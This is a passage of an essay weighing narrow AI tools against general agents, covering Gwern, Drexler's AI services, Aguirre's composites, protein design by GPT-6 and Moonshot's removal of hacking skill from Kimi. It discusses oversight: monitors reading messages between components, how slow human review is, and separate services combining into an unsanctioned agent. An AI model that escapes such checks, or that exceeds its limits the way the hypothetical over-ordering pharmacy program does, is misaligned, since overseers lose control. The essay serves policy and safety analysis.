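Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a laboratory knows that an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point to within one degree. Each test shows only whether the alloy melts at a given temperature. A program needs about 2,000 tests if the temperatures are random. If it picks each temperature itself, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten.

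Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed set of data. Recordings of a robot arm moving at random would contain hardly any successful grips, so a program could not learn gripping from them. It can improve if it controls the arm, tries its best movement and adjusts based on the result. Records of experts contain few examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a program trained on those records may behave badly in unusual conditions. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

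Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. Its possible strategies therefore include all of a tool's strategies and others, so its best strategy cannot be worse than the tool's best. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting does not help, and that it plans far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern also grants that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the two are equally intelligent.

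The proof compares the best possible strategies, but training may produce a much worse one. A larger set of strategies also contains worse failures. If a pharmacy lets its advisory program place orders, the program may prevent a shortage or order a thousand times too much. The argument is therefore a reason to expect people to build agents, but it doesn't show that agents are safe.

Most of Gwern's examples also involve actions inside a computer, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine, which examples to train on or how many layers a network should have. AlphaGo's actions were moves on a simulated board, and it is still a narrow system. A developer can let a program learn by acting in a simulator, then fix its weights and release it as a tool. Drexler similarly argues that although learning and competence go together in people, a trained AI system can work without learning anything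 further, and each released version can stay fixed.

Gwern's argument is stronger for work that nobody can simulate well, such as negotiating with customers, because a system learns that work fastest by dealing with real people. But this gives companies a reason to build autonomous agents, which could still be narrow, such as one that handles only refunds.

### General ability from many services

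In a report written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposed a way to get general ability without a general agent. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a bounded task for a client. One service develops new services, so the collection can take on new kinds of task without any single system being able to do everything.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that plans ambulance routes. The development services would work roughly as follows:

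1. They interpret the request and ask the hospital to clarify it.
2. They suggest possible designs, using predictions of what people would approve or object to.
3. They build the program and test it.
4. They monitor the released program, collect feedback and produce an upgraded version.

Because the route planner does not rewrite itself, testers can examine it for as long as they like before release, and the developers can combine the experience of every hospital that uses it.

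Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. A translation system turns one text into another, and then its task is done. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, but training for quality and efficiency would direct all its computation to translating. It would gain nothing from acquiring money or avoiding being switched off, so he sees no reason for it to pursue such aims, however intelligent it is.

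Such a translator performs a narrow task, but its network may encode very broad knowledge, so it may be as hard to inspect as a chatbot's.

Drexler also expected little demand for general agents, because services could supply everything people would want from them. AI companies instead sell general models and give them tools to act with, and Yampolskiy said in Seoul that much current development aims at a "drop-in employee" able to learn many different jobs in an organisation. Drexler warned that even under his model, services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers needed to study how to stop a group of services from behaving like an agent when none of its members is one.

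### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Two simple programs can each meet their specification and still cause trouble together. Suppose two online bookshops use programs to set their prices. The first shop's program charges 5% more than the second shop, and the second shop's program charges 1% less than the first. An engineer can prove that neither program sets a price more than 5% from its rival's. But if they take turns, each round multiplies the price by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04. After 100 rounds, a £20 book costs more than £950, and both programs still meet their specifications.

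A rule that neither program may charge more than £40 would have prevented this, because each program can obey it whatever the other does. Limits like this still hold when engineers connect the parts, but a property that compares one part's behaviour with another's may not, so engineers have to check it by analysing the whole loop.

Connecting systems can also create abilities that none of them has alone. A hospital might have one service that reads patients' records but has no internet access, and another that sends emails but cannot open the records. Neither can leak a diagnosis unless staff let the first write messages for the second to send. In the same way, the loop Tallinn described to Karnofsky turns a planner that cannot act and a program that only follows instructions into an agent.

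Adding up the risks of a system's parts can underestimate the risk of the whole. If a system has 50 parts, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing during a job, the chance that any of them fails is at most 50 in a million. This holds even if the failures are connected, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But a system can also fail while every part works, as when the bookshops' prices rose without a fault in either program. Ruling this out requires a specification for the whole system and a proof that correct parts will meet it. Melo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by allowing only combinations that provably preserve the property they want.

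Aguirre believes that composites can stay controllable. In Keep The Future Human, he describes systems that combine AI with ordinary software. Some of the parts could be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI, and only the composite as a whole would be both highly general and highly capable. He sets several conditions:

- People stay closely involved and do not delegate the important decisions.
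- Wherever the system acts on its own, a guarantee limits what it can do.
- The parts communicate in a form that people can follow, even if a less readable form would be more efficient.

He concedes that composites may take more engineering effort than one enormous network. His caps on computation are partly meant to offset this by ruling out such a network.

These conditions would help. Monitors can read the messages between parts, and Drexler points out that designers can limit the information and resources each part receives, even if they cannot see how it works inside. But if the composite is as general and capable as Aguirre hopes, only its low autonomy keeps it out of the category he wants to ban. Its safety then depends heavily on the people who make the decisions, and Gwern expects companies to remove them because they slow it down. Monitoring also takes time. If the parts exchange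 10,000 messages during a job, one person spending half a minute on each would need more than 80 hours to read them.

A fixed limit on the whole composite system, such as a spending cap, does not depend on people keeping up with what the system does. However, it does not make the system's advice good or honest.

### Protein design by a general model

Protein research has long been the favourite example of what narrow AI can do. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general GPT-6 models could do some of the same work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests with a partner, Onava. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked with the site where a new protein should attach. It wrote code that generated shapes for small proteins to fit those sites. A specialised model then proposed amino-acid sequences that would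 produce those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 were for one target and only one for another. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, though these depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding.

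OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests. The table combines results from Infobae and from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The docking result is for GPT-6.2, and the others are for an unreleased OpenAI model.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% successful | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
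| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% successful | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Docking, or finding how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93% accurate | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general models therefore did better at some tasks and far worse at predicting whole structures, the task AlphaFold made famous and Yampolskiy cited. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, still considers specialised systems necessary for key stages, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects them to remain better at most individual tasks, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI*. But UA.News also describes tests in which Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised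 ones at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins.

These results give some support to the advocates of narrow tools, since biologists who used only specialised models would still have the best available methods for several steps. But each specialised model accepts only particular kinds of input, and making several work together takes expertise. With a general model, a researcher can switch from designing a protein to docking a molecule by typing a new instruction. Many laboratories might accept somewhat lower accuracy for this convenience, so specialised models could lose users even if they remain the best at their tasks.

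OpenAI's procedure also resembles Drexler's services, because several bounded systems each did part of the job. But a general model did the creative part. Aguirre requires that no component be close to AGI, and it is doubtful whether GPT-6.2 meets that condition.

### Taking one skill out of a general model

Developers might instead start with a general model and remove the abilities they consider dangerous. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights, and a company cannot monitor or restrict a model that runs on other people's computers. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that the developers noticed material about hacking had ended up in both the training text and the practice tasks, so they removed it and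 kept the material on general programming.

The company then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports a score of 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, but the model still did better than the previous Kimi model, so its other improvements more than made up for the missing material.

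A likely explanation is that hacking and ordinary programming use many of the same skills. A programmer who can find a flaw to repair it has done much of the work of exploiting it. Moonshot could probably have lowered the score further by removing more material, but eventually the model would have become worse at programming. The result covers one model and one skill, and an ability that depends on rare facts might be easier to remove.

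It still suggests that turning a general model into a narrow one would be difficult. Moonshot tried to remove only one skill, and a narrow system would have to lose almost all of them. Aguirre suggests less drastic measures, such as training models that cannot plan far ahead, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. He also suggests that a developer could split a fixed computing budget equally between general training and training in a particular field. The resulting system would be superhuman in that field and nearly human elsewhere, so it would not be narrow, but it would avoid the combination that Aguirre wants to ban.

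### What the advocates concede

Aguirre claims only that tools are not inherently unsafe, likening them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. A capable tool could give a would-be poisoner the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists. Tools could also produce addictive content tailored to one person and, over several years, displace many workers. In a later essay series, which the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* summarises, he calls for limits on access to AI tools and for legal liability.

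He considers these risks "probably manageable", at least while the tools are about as powerful as the most advanced systems of early 2025. General models are now well beyond that level, and GPT-6.2 has helped design proteins that attach to their targets, so his assessment may not apply to the best tools now available.

He also accepts that medical progress would be slower without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. He thinks the delay is justified because new treatments would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society, and because almost everyone would still benefit if people waited until AGI was safe. In the meantime, they could do a great deal with the AI they already have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models at the level of GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of extraordinary economic growth.

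The word "almost" covers the people who would die while waiting. Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year and doing without AGI delays the cure by five years. Up to 2.5 million people would die because of the delay. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would kill 3,200 times as many. If the only aim were to save as many lives as possible, the delay would therefore be worth accepting as long as doing without AGI reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.03 percentage points. The reduction would have to be much larger if cures for many diseases were delayed at once. Nobody has measured how much a ban would reduce the risk, so people who accept the rest of the calculation can still disagree about the ban.

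What people would give up also depends on how long the restrictions last. Aguirre and most of the experts Foresight interviewed envision temporary restrictions. Yampolskiy would lift his ban once someone found a reliable way to control superintelligence, but he believes that nobody can, so he accepts that the ban would in effect be permanent. If he is right, the ban would mean permanently giving up any cure that only a superintelligent system could find.
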